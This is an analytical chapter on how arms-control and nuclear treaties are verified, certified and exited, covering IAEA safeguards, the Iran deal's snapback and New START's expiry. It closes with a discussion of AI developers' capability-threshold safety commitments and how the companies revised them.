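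The experts based the detection goals on conversion times, but in every row the goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time. A state could therefore finish its bomb components before the inspectors were due to notice, which leaves no time for a response. Cochran objects that even detection within the conversion time would be too late, because the agency's staff would still have to report to its board, and the board to the United Nations Security Council. The conversion times are cautious, though, because the experts assumed that the state had already built and tested everything else it needed, and they left out transport and final assembly. Cochran finds the shortest time realistic, since in 1945 American scientists probably made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

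He also argues that the significant quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. Even at the present figures, measurement error can hide a diversion. A small plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tons of used fuel a year handles about 800 kilograms of plutonium. If its accounts are typically off by 0.5 to 1 per cent, 4 to 8 kilograms a year could go missing without exceeding the usual error. At a plant ten times larger, a significant quantity could go missing this way in little more than a month.

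### Sampling, satellites and informers

Inspectors can rarely visit every site. Suppose a state has declared 100 sites, 5 of them are in violation, and inspectors choose 20 at random. They miss the violation only if all five bad sites are among the 80 they do not visit. The chance of that is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

so they have a 68 per cent chance of catching at least one. To raise it to 90 per cent, they would have to visit 37 sites. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions, always with 20 visits.

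| Situation | Chance of catching at least one violation |
|---|---|
| 5 of 100 declared sites in violation | 68% |
| Only 1 site in violation | 20% |
| 5 in violation, but a visit reveals a violation only half the time | 41% |
| 5 in violation, and satellite images correctly rule out 50 innocent sites | 93% |
| 5 in violation, and 50 insiders each have a 1% chance of reporting it | 81% |
| All 5 violations at undeclared sites, with no other evidence | 0% |
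| All 5 at undeclared sites, with the same 50 insiders | 39% |

Declarations give inspectors a list of sites to choose from. They also make any undeclared site suspicious in itself, so inspectors who find one don't have to prove its purpose. Satellite images help inspectors choose where to go but can miss small plants. Cochran cites an estimate by Marvin Miller that a centrifuge plant able to make a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium each year could fit into about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts.

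An insider can reveal what samples and satellites would miss. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. But informers can be wrong. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball described mobile germ-weapon laboratories that did not exist, and the United States cited them in its case for the 2003 invasion.

Repeated visits also improve the chance of catching a violation. If inspectors draw a new sample every three months and the violations stay where they are, the chance rises to 90 per cent after two rounds and 99 per cent after four. But a state with a breakout time of four months might face only one round. It could also move the evidence. The IAEA's glossary lists concealment methods such as installing dummy fuel and borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection. Inspectors can make borrowing harder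 by arriving at several plants at once without warning.

### Inspections that help an attacker

States limit where inspectors can go, even though inspectors cost little compared with weapons or wars. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this by a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection that reassures one side can also show it where the other is vulnerable to attack.

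In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches. The first keeps its promise if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

In each period, τ is the chance that the watching state detects cheating and λ is the chance that cheating succeeds. S is the two states' combined gain from the deal, G is what a successful cheater gains compared with being caught, k is the cost of cheating, and δ is the discount factor. The left side is the largest reward the cheater could expect to lose when its cheating is detected, and the right side is its expected gain. If δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, S is 1, G is 8 and k is 0.1, the chance of detection must be at least 65 per cent per period. If λ is 0.05 instead, the minimum falls to 25 per cent.

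There is also an upper limit to inspection. Beyond it, the watching state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If only surprise visits to military bases can provide a 65 per cent chance of detection, and those visits go beyond the upper limit, no deal is possible. Without the trade-off, some level of inspection would always support a deal in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. (The model leaves out false alarms, which would make a deal harder to sustain because an honest state might be punished.)

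Iraq went on obstructing inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programmes. Inspections could have put Saddam Hussein himself at risk. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them, and the office that concealed the programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection teams to contact plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether an inspection would endanger the regime. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. In 1938 the naval powers had correctly drawn a similar inference from Japan's silence. A treaty that treats a refusal to answer as a trigger should therefore first offer states a way to answer without exposing other secrets.

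Between the world wars, governments limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman say spies could easily observe large warships, while limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections. British ministers feared that inspectors would discover how small Britain's military stocks were, and that France would then doubt Britain's promise to help defend it. This explanation fits armies better than ships. The Admiralty thought that others would readily detect a ship far above the limits, but in 1938 the treaty powers had no proof that Japan was building one, the *Yamato*.

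The negotiations on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s show that better methods can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At a missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning the design of permitted ones.

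These cases support the claim that the trade-off can prevent agreements. The arms races they belong to account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure indicates how much was at stake but doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Domestic politics may also matter. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

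### Technologies with civilian twins

The severity of the trade-off between inspecting closely and protecting secrets depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) proposes that two properties matter most: how easily others can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely used.

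| | Few uses, mostly separate from other systems | Many uses across the armed forces or the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military uses easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of checks | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military uses hard to recognise | Nuclear technology and chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and spacecraft since 1970: talks or proposals, but no agreement |

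A nuclear plant can supply a power station or a bomb program, so inspectors have to go inside to check which. They learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but they raised no wider military concern.

Spacecraft became harder to regulate by treaty as they improved. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there, because American officials thought they could identify such weapons with their own intelligence. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might disclose information and create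 "an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989, even though the two governments agreed on missile inspections in 1987.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies in 29 episodes, since some technologies changed category over time. They count 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. Five episodes involved widely used technology that is hard to recognise. Of these, only the one on biological weapons led to an agreement, and that agreement has no inspections. But Vaynman and Volpe judged the categories and outcomes themselves, and one of the supporting cases is motor vehicles, which governments may never have wanted to limit.

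The two studies also explain the missile talks differently. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in the 1960s, but the two superpowers agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the missiles themselves, which moved into underground silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads. Both changes happened at about the same time, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

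Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail because its military uses will be hard to tell from civilian ones and AI will be present almost everywhere. They suggest regulating what states do with it instead, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Other proposals try to avoid the problem by inspecting chips and data centres.

### Who decides

The evidence still has to satisfy a certifier. There are four main kinds.

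| Certifier | Speed | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the parties | Days or weeks | Its own intelligence | It has an interest in the answer |
| A joint commission | Until both sides agree | Whatever the parties share | Either side can block a finding |
| An international secretariat | Months or years | Inspections and declarations | It needs the state's cooperation |
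| A court | Years | What the parties submit, and expert witnesses | The states must accept its jurisdiction |

Joint commissions can clear up misunderstandings, but they can't settle a dispute that one side wants to keep open. In 1983, American satellites found a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty's joint commission could not rule against either country, and the Soviet Union did not concede the violation until 1989.

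A court can rule that a condition has not been met, even when a party claims it has. In 2014, after hearing scientists from both sides, the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling was not "for purposes of scientific research", the condition for an exemption from the international ban. Japan ended the programme, but the case had taken almost four years, and the hunt continued during that time. That would be too long for a duty that depends on a fast-moving technology.

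A neutral secretariat can also ease the trade-off between transparency and security by reporting only whether a state has complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both sides trust the secretariat to report honestly and keep spies out.

An expert finding can change a state's obligations. For example, the IAEA can inspect some plants less intensively once it reaches the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. Its staff may draw this conclusion only if they find no sign that the state has diverted declared material, produced undeclared material at declared sites, or hidden material or activities anywhere else. By the end of 2024, the IAEA was using this lighter system in 71 of the 75 states with the broader conclusion, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency.

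The agency may also be unable to determine whether a condition has been met. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions for states that still use an outdated version of its protocol for countries with very little nuclear material, because it cannot do enough checks there. The stakes were much higher in Iran, which had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, more than nine significant quantities. In 2025 the IAEA's director general said that the agency could not give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped to resolve the agency's open questions. This did not prove that Iran was building a bomb.

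Governments decide what follows from such a report. The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, had asked for a full assessment, and the agency's staff delivered it in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 12 June 2025 the board declared by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, Solomon (2025) welcomed the resolution on behalf of the United States, Britain, France and Germany, but Iran rejected it. The standard safeguards agreement allows arbitration of many disputes with the agency, but not of this kind of finding.

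Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Iranian officials accused the agency of having helped make the attacks possible. Iran then passed a law restricting its cooperation with the agency. The United States objected to the law that September in its *U.S. Statement* (2025). By November inspectors had returned to many of the sites the attacks had not hit, but the IAEA's director general said they still lacked full access. The attacks had made it harder to find out what had happened to the uranium.

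The 2015 Iran nuclear deal set a fallback date in case inspectors could not certify that its condition for further sanctions relief had been met. The relief was due when the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities, or in October 2023, whichever came first. The agency never reached that conclusion, so the relief fell due on the fixed date. Britain, France and Germany kept their sanctions anyway, on the grounds that Iran was breaking the deal's limits.

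## Withdrawal, expiry and the return of sanctions

A government that signs a treaty about a technology whose capabilities are not yet known may later find that the terms endanger it, so it is more willing to sign if it can withdraw. But if withdrawal is easy, it can leave as soon as the treaty starts to constrain it, and the other parties know this when they sign. Negotiators therefore have to decide how difficult withdrawal should be.

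### The price of an escape

An escape clause lets a state temporarily suspend its obligations without breaking or ending the agreement. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) model such clauses in trade agreements, where governments can't foresee how hard their industries will press for protection. Each period, a government can comply, use the clause and accept an agreed penalty, or break the agreement, which ends cooperation permanently.

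Suppose that exceeding a limit gains a state 3 in an ordinary year and 20 in an emergency, and that the agreement's future is worth 15 to it. (In the full model that value depends on the price of escape, but here it is fixed.)

| Price of escape | Ordinary year | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes | Escapes |
| 10 | Complies | Escapes, then returns |
| 18 | Complies | Breaks the agreement for good |

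Any penalty between 3 and 15 for using the escape clause keeps the state in the agreement and limits its escapes to emergencies. With a penalty of 1, the state never keeps the limit. With a penalty of 18, it does better in an emergency by breaking the agreement, because it gains 20 and loses 15. If the state valued the agreement's future at more than 20, it would comply even in an emergency and wouldn't need the clause.

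Nobody has to force the state to pay, because refusing would count as breaking the agreement. An international body only has to tell the other states whether the state has paid. Rosendorff and Milner add that an escape clause can make the initial agreement easier to reach. States have less reason to hold out for better terms, the problem Fearon described, if the terms they accept won't bind them in every future year.

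Trade law offers some evidence that governments use an escape clause less when it costs them more. Under the main escape clause of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government had to compensate the exporting countries or accept retaliation. Anti-dumping duties, which a government can put on goods sold below fair value, usually cost it less. American industries and officials started only 92 cases under the domestic version of the escape clause between 1975 and 1990, while governments worldwide used anti-dumping rules more than 2,000 times between 1970 and about 2000. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different countries and periods, and Rosendorff and Milner leave a systematic test to others.

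Their model is harder to apply to weapons. A country can remove a tariff after a bad year, but a state that suspends an arms limit for a year may keep the weapons it built. The escalator clause in the 1930 naval treaty dealt with this through a different kind of penalty. If one navy exceeded its limits, the other two could build in proportion.

### Notice periods

Withdrawal clauses are more common than clauses allowing temporary escape. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, reports that the average agreement in her random sample has a withdrawal clause and no escape clause. Many agreements also have a limited duration, including more than 80 per cent of the economic ones and just over half of the environmental ones.

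A withdrawal clause usually requires notice. According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), the right to leave insures a state against changed conditions, while a long notice period protects the others against a sudden exit. Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) analysed notice periods in 86 agreements. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) places four months at the 28th percentile of these periods, so roughly seven in ten agreements require longer notice. Some well-known arms treaties have notice periods near the short end of the range.

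| Treaty | Earliest notice | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Any time | 3 months |
| New START (American and Russian nuclear forces) | Any time | 3 months |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Any time | 150 days |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Any time | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 3 years after entry into force | 12 months |
| Energy Charter Treaty | 5 years after entry into force | 12 months, but existing investments stay protected for 20 more years |

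If state B would need a year to restart its weapons programme, three months' notice of withdrawal from state A leaves B exposed for nine months. But a long notice period is dangerous for A if it wants to leave because an outsider is arming, so drafters have to guess which danger is greater.

A waiting period can also outlast a government. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the agreement's three-year waiting period prevented him from giving notice until November 2019, and the exit took effect a year later. His successor rejoined, so the United States was out for only 107 days, according to Huikuri (2023). When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the waiting period was over, so leaving took one year.

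A state that expects to become stronger loses more by accepting a treaty that is hard to leave. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that such a state will often demand either an easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. A and B therefore have reason to settle the notice period while neither knows which of them will be ahead.

The political scientist Averell Schmidt finds, using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, that leaving a treaty damages a state's relations with the remaining members, who later ratify fewer agreements with it.

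### What the law allows

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the main legal ways to end or leave a treaty.

| Route | When a state can use it |
|---|---|
| Agreement (Article 54) | The treaty's own terms allow it, or all parties consent |
| Silence (Article 56) | The treaty has no exit clause, but the parties meant to allow exit or its nature implies a right to leave. Twelve months' notice |
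| Breach (Article 60) | Another party has committed a material breach |
| Fundamental change of circumstances (Article 62) | A change that the parties did not foresee has removed an essential basis of their consent and radically transformed the duties still to be performed |

Many arms treaties use Article 54 by including an "extraordinary events" withdrawal clause like the one in the CFE treaty. The events must be related to the treaty's subject, and a withdrawing party normally has to describe them in its notice. But that party decides for itself whether the events have jeopardised its supreme interests, so the others have little legal basis for rejecting its reasons.

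Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the other one can then end it. If it has more, all the others must agree to end it, but a party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If a material breach by one party radically changes everyone's position, as it can in a disarmament agreement, any other party can suspend its own duties.

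A state that lawfully withdraws from a treaty remains responsible for what it did before leaving. Helfer's *Exiting Custom* (2010) lists this among the consequences of withdrawal, along with duties to act in good faith and give reasonable notice.

Article 62 offers little help to parties that have planned for an uncertain future. If A and B agree on what will happen when a technology works, neither can later call its arrival unforeseen. A might argue that nobody foresaw how powerful the technology would be, but it would also have to prove that this radically transformed its remaining duties. The more thoroughly negotiators discuss possible developments, the fewer of them a party can later rely on under Article 62. If they want a particular development to release a party, they have to write that into the treaty.

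### The dams on the Danube

The International Court of Justice applied these rules in the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros case. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, largely on environmental grounds, and in May 1992 announced that it was ending the treaty. Czechoslovakia went ahead with its own version of the project and diverted much of the river that October.

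Hungary argued that circumstances had changed fundamentally because both countries had given up communism, the project was less profitable, and people knew more about the environment. In September 1997 the judges rejected each point. They found that the political system was not an essential basis of an agreement to produce power, control floods and improve navigation. The expected profits had fallen, but not enough to transform the two countries' duties. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and the treaty had articles that let the parties take account of it.

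Hungary also argued that Czechoslovakia had breached the treaty. The court agreed that diverting the river was unlawful, but Czechoslovakia did this only after Hungary had given notice of termination. Hungary had also broken the treaty first. The judges held by 11 votes to 4 that the notice had not ended the treaty, and they told Hungary and Slovakia, Czechoslovakia's successor, to negotiate. The ruling makes it risky for a state to leave a treaty because it expects the other side to breach it, even if the breach later happens.

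### Two uses of "extraordinary events"

On 13 December 2001 President Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He cited as extraordinary events that other states and terrorists were trying to acquire weapons of mass destruction, and that some states were developing long-range missiles. These were gradual trends, and Russia had not broken the treaty. President Putin called the decision a mistake but did not dispute the right to leave. The treaty's limits and Agreed Statement D, which covered future kinds of missile defence, ended on 13 June 2002. Construction of interceptor silos in Alaska began two days later.

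The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002 seemed to have few consequences at the time. Russia announced the next day that it would no longer be bound by START II, but that arms reduction treaty had never taken effect, and the two presidents had already signed a new agreement on nuclear warheads that May. More serious consequences may have come later. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to American missile defences, though Russia might have developed some of them anyway.

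North Korea first gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before the required three months were up. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of the original notice remained. Many governments replied that it had to give a full three months' notice again. Some also doubted that a state could leave while it was violating its inspection agreement.

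The treaty does not name anyone to decide such disputes, and its members never agreed on whether North Korea had left. They have put the question aside at their meetings since. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the Security Council demanded that the country return to the treaty and imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

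North Korea acquired nuclear technology while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), then withdrew when the treaty became inconvenient. A longer notice period would have made little difference, since inspectors were already out of the country when it announced its withdrawal. A treaty could require a departing state to return what it received as a member or keep it under inspection. Governments have proposed this for nuclear material and equipment, but the NPT contains no such rule.

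### The end of New START

A treaty with an end date lets a state stop complying after that date without having to justify it. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The treaty was to last ten years from February 2011, and the parties could extend it once, by up to five years. They extended it by the full five years in 2021.

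The United States and Russia halted New START inspections during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 but promised to keep to its numerical limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. The Trump administration preferred to seek a better agreement that included China, as Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) recounts, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

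According to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), the United States and Russia reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months ended in August, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals.

By December 2026 no limits had replaced the treaty. On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", which the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls modest and non-committal. The United States and Russia still apply older measures to reduce the risk of accidental war, such as notifying each other before missile launches. The negotiators of 2010 could have included a provision keeping the limits in force during talks, as Fearon's work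 on bargaining would suggest. But Russia had already stopped allowing inspections, so the United States might still have rejected an extension.

### The calendar of the Iran deal

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, combined most kinds of condition. Iran negotiated it with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. It proceeded in stages marked by five named days.

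| Day | Date | What set the date | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finalisation Day | 14 July 2015 | The end of the talks | The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 |
| Adoption Day | 18 October 2015 | 90 days after that endorsement | All sides began preparations |
| Implementation Day | 16 January 2016 | The IAEA confirmed that Iran had cut back its programme | The main sanctions relief began |
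| Transition Day | 18 October 2023 | Eight years after Adoption Day, or earlier if the IAEA reached its broader conclusion | More relief fell due |
| Termination Day | 18 October 2025 | Ten years after Adoption Day | Resolution 2231 would end, unless the old sanctions had returned |

Implementation Day worked as planned. Iran put about two thirds of its centrifuges into storage, shipped some 11 tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. Inspectors checked the work, and the other governments lifted or suspended sanctions the same day.

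The restrictions on Iran also had different lifespans. The United Nations arms embargo ended after five years, and the main limits on centrifuges were to last ten. The caps on uranium stocks and enrichment were to last fifteen years, and some monitoring of uranium production twenty-five. Critics said Iran only had to wait for the limits to expire. President Obama conceded in 2015 that Iran's breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about thirteen years. Supporters replied that the ban on nuclear weapons was permanent and that Iran would not have accepted permanent limits on its civil programme.

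### The American exit

Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. The deal was a set of political commitments, not a ratified treaty, and it had no withdrawal clause, so he didn't have to give notice. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the deal's limits. Trump objected to the expiry dates and to what the deal left out, chiefly Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups in the region. The United States reimposed its sanctions in two stages by that November.

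These sanctions also threatened foreign companies that dealt with Iran, so most of those companies left. Britain, France and Germany set up a channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction. Iran kept to the limits for a year and then began to exceed them step by step, relying on a paragraph that let it stop meeting its obligations if others did not meet theirs. It passed the 300-kilogram cap on enriched uranium in July 2019 and began enriching to 60 per cent in April 2021.

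The deal had a severe penalty for an Iranian breach but none for an American one. Iran's only remedy was to reduce its own compliance, which left the other participants with less of what they had bargained for.

### A penalty that no veto could stop

A snapback restores suspended penalties unless a new decision prevents it. Normally, any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto new sanctions. But under Resolution 2231, a participant in the Iran nuclear deal could start a 30-day period by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to block the sanctions' return, while the United States, Britain or France could veto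 any attempt to continue the relief.

The United States tried to use this procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected, and the Council took no action. The Biden administration dropped the claim in 2021. The negotiators had protected the penalty against a veto but had not said whether a state that had left could still trigger it.

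Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the nuclear deal. On 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, they gave the 30 days' notice required to restore UN sanctions. They offered to put off the deadline if Iran resumed talks with Washington, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. They could not have waited much longer to give notice, because the 30 days had to end before 18 October, when the procedure for restoring sanctions would expire.

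On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief got four votes. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Neither resolution got the nine votes it needed, so no Western government had to use its veto.

Russia and China say the sanctions never lawfully returned. They argue that the United States caused the crisis by leaving the deal, and that the three European governments lost the right to use snapback by breaking their own commitments. Asharq Al-Awsat's *هيئة بحرية بريطانية* reports that they also argue resolution 2231 ended in October 2025. But the resolution would have ended then only if the old sanctions had not already returned, so this argument depends on the snapback being invalid. The complaint about the Europeans has some force, since they withheld the relief due in 2023. But they were responding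 to Iranian breaches, and unlike the United States in 2020, they were plainly still participants.

### After the sanctions returned

The dispute moved to enforcement. The snapback restored a Security Council committee to oversee the sanctions, but Russia and China opposed its work. In March 2026 the Council had to vote on whether it could meet to discuss the committee's work. Russia and China had been unable to veto the return of the sanctions. In September, however, they vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who monitored compliance, which 11 of the 15 members supported, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal* (2026). enikos.gr's *ΟΗΑ* reports that France suggested governments might monitor the sanctions themselves, as some have done for North Korea.

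The renewed sanctions also did not bring back the inspectors. Earlier in September 2025, Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections, but Iran abandoned that agreement after the sanctions returned. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April, and a memorandum in June allowed 60 days for talks, but the memorandum soon collapsed over control of the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

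In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. On 13 November the agency asked for access to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran is believed to keep highly enriched uranium and where vehicles had been coming and going, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The day before, Trump had said the United States did not need a deal. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran insists its enriched uranium will not leave the country.

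Snapback achieved its designers' main aim, since three governments used it to restore United Nations sanctions over the objections of two permanent members of the Security Council. It may also have helped win support for the deal in 2015. It was weaker as a deterrent. Iran exceeded the deal's limits for six years before anyone successfully used snapback, although American sanctions had by then taken away most of the trade Iran could have lost. China, which buys most of Iran's exported oil, rejects the restored sanctions, so they add less pressure than they would if every state enforced them.

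The procedure also restored all six resolutions at once, which made it too severe for Iran's first small breaches and left the Europeans with no comparable threat once they had used it. A graduated version could have restored one measure for each limit that Iran exceeded.

The sanctions are harder to lift than to reimpose. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) reported in June that any economic relief for Iran would have to go through a deeply divided Security Council. Lifting the sanctions takes a new resolution, and this time any permanent member can veto it. The 2015 agreement could have included a second automatic rule, ending the reimposed sanctions once inspectors confirmed that Iran was back within the limits.

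## AI capability thresholds as conditions

The Iran deal had inspectors, and other governments could punish a breach. AI companies have made conditional commitments without either. A company promises to have certain safeguards ready by the time one of its models reaches a capability threshold, or else to stop. Like the Moon Agreement's mining clause, such a promise can go years without taking effect. But the company itself usually sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

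### Karnofsky's weapons example

In an if-then commitment, an AI developer names a dangerous capability and promises particular safeguards for any model that has it. If the developer can't have the safeguards ready in time, it delays the model's release or further development. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make them, but a capable model could act as an expert adviser to anyone. The threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky imagines this person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

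The ideal test would ask two groups of such people to make a weapon, one with the model and one without it. Nobody can run that experiment safely. Testers could use a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that can't spread between people, but this is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the part of the model, then turn the conversations into quick questions for real models. Most tests in 2024 were simpler still and asked about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but one that does well may or may not be, so the questions are useful only while models still fail them.

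Once a model has the capability, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably prevents a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

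A developer that can't provide these safeguards must not release or even store the model. In practice it would probably have to pause development before reaching the threshold, so Karnofsky suggests that the duty should begin when tests show that the capability is near. (The warning-time formula gives treaty drafters the same advice.)

People who disagree about the future can accept such a promise for different reasons. Those who expect the capability soon also expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it will never come expect to have to do little more than run tests. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, because in the long run they would not stop companies from racing towards large profits. He also suggested that early versions could include an "escape clause" for a developer whose less careful rival is close to building a more capable model.

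### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made the first joint version of the promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it would keep the risks below them. The Carnegie Endowment paper quotes the companies' commitment that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They had until the next summit, in France in 2025, to publish their plans.

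The companies jointly promised that each would make its own commitments, which it could later rewrite. They did not agree on a single threshold or test. Governments would have a say in the thresholds only "as appropriate", and nobody outside a company had the job of deciding whether it had crossed one.

### How the promises fared

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, committed to pause release and development as needed to keep its safeguards in step with its models. It dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

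This resembles Karnofsky's escape clause, but the exception may apply most of the time. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a company will seldom have the lead that would oblige it to stop. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* similarly objects that Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down only if every rival did "never has to be kept", because at least one rival will never slow down. The naval escalator clause of 1930 was narrower, since it let a party exceed a limit only by the amount it had told the others it needed.

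OpenAI's 2023 framework was stricter than its current one. It rated risks from "low" to "critical". OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was rated "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was "high" or lower. In 2025, OpenAI replaced these rules with a more general test of whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

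On 1 September 2026 OpenAI placed its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities. The release can count as keeping the promise because the framework allows OpenAI to release a dangerous model with sufficient safeguards, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Under the 2023 text, OpenAI would have made the same decision in a different form, by grading its own models after adding safeguards.

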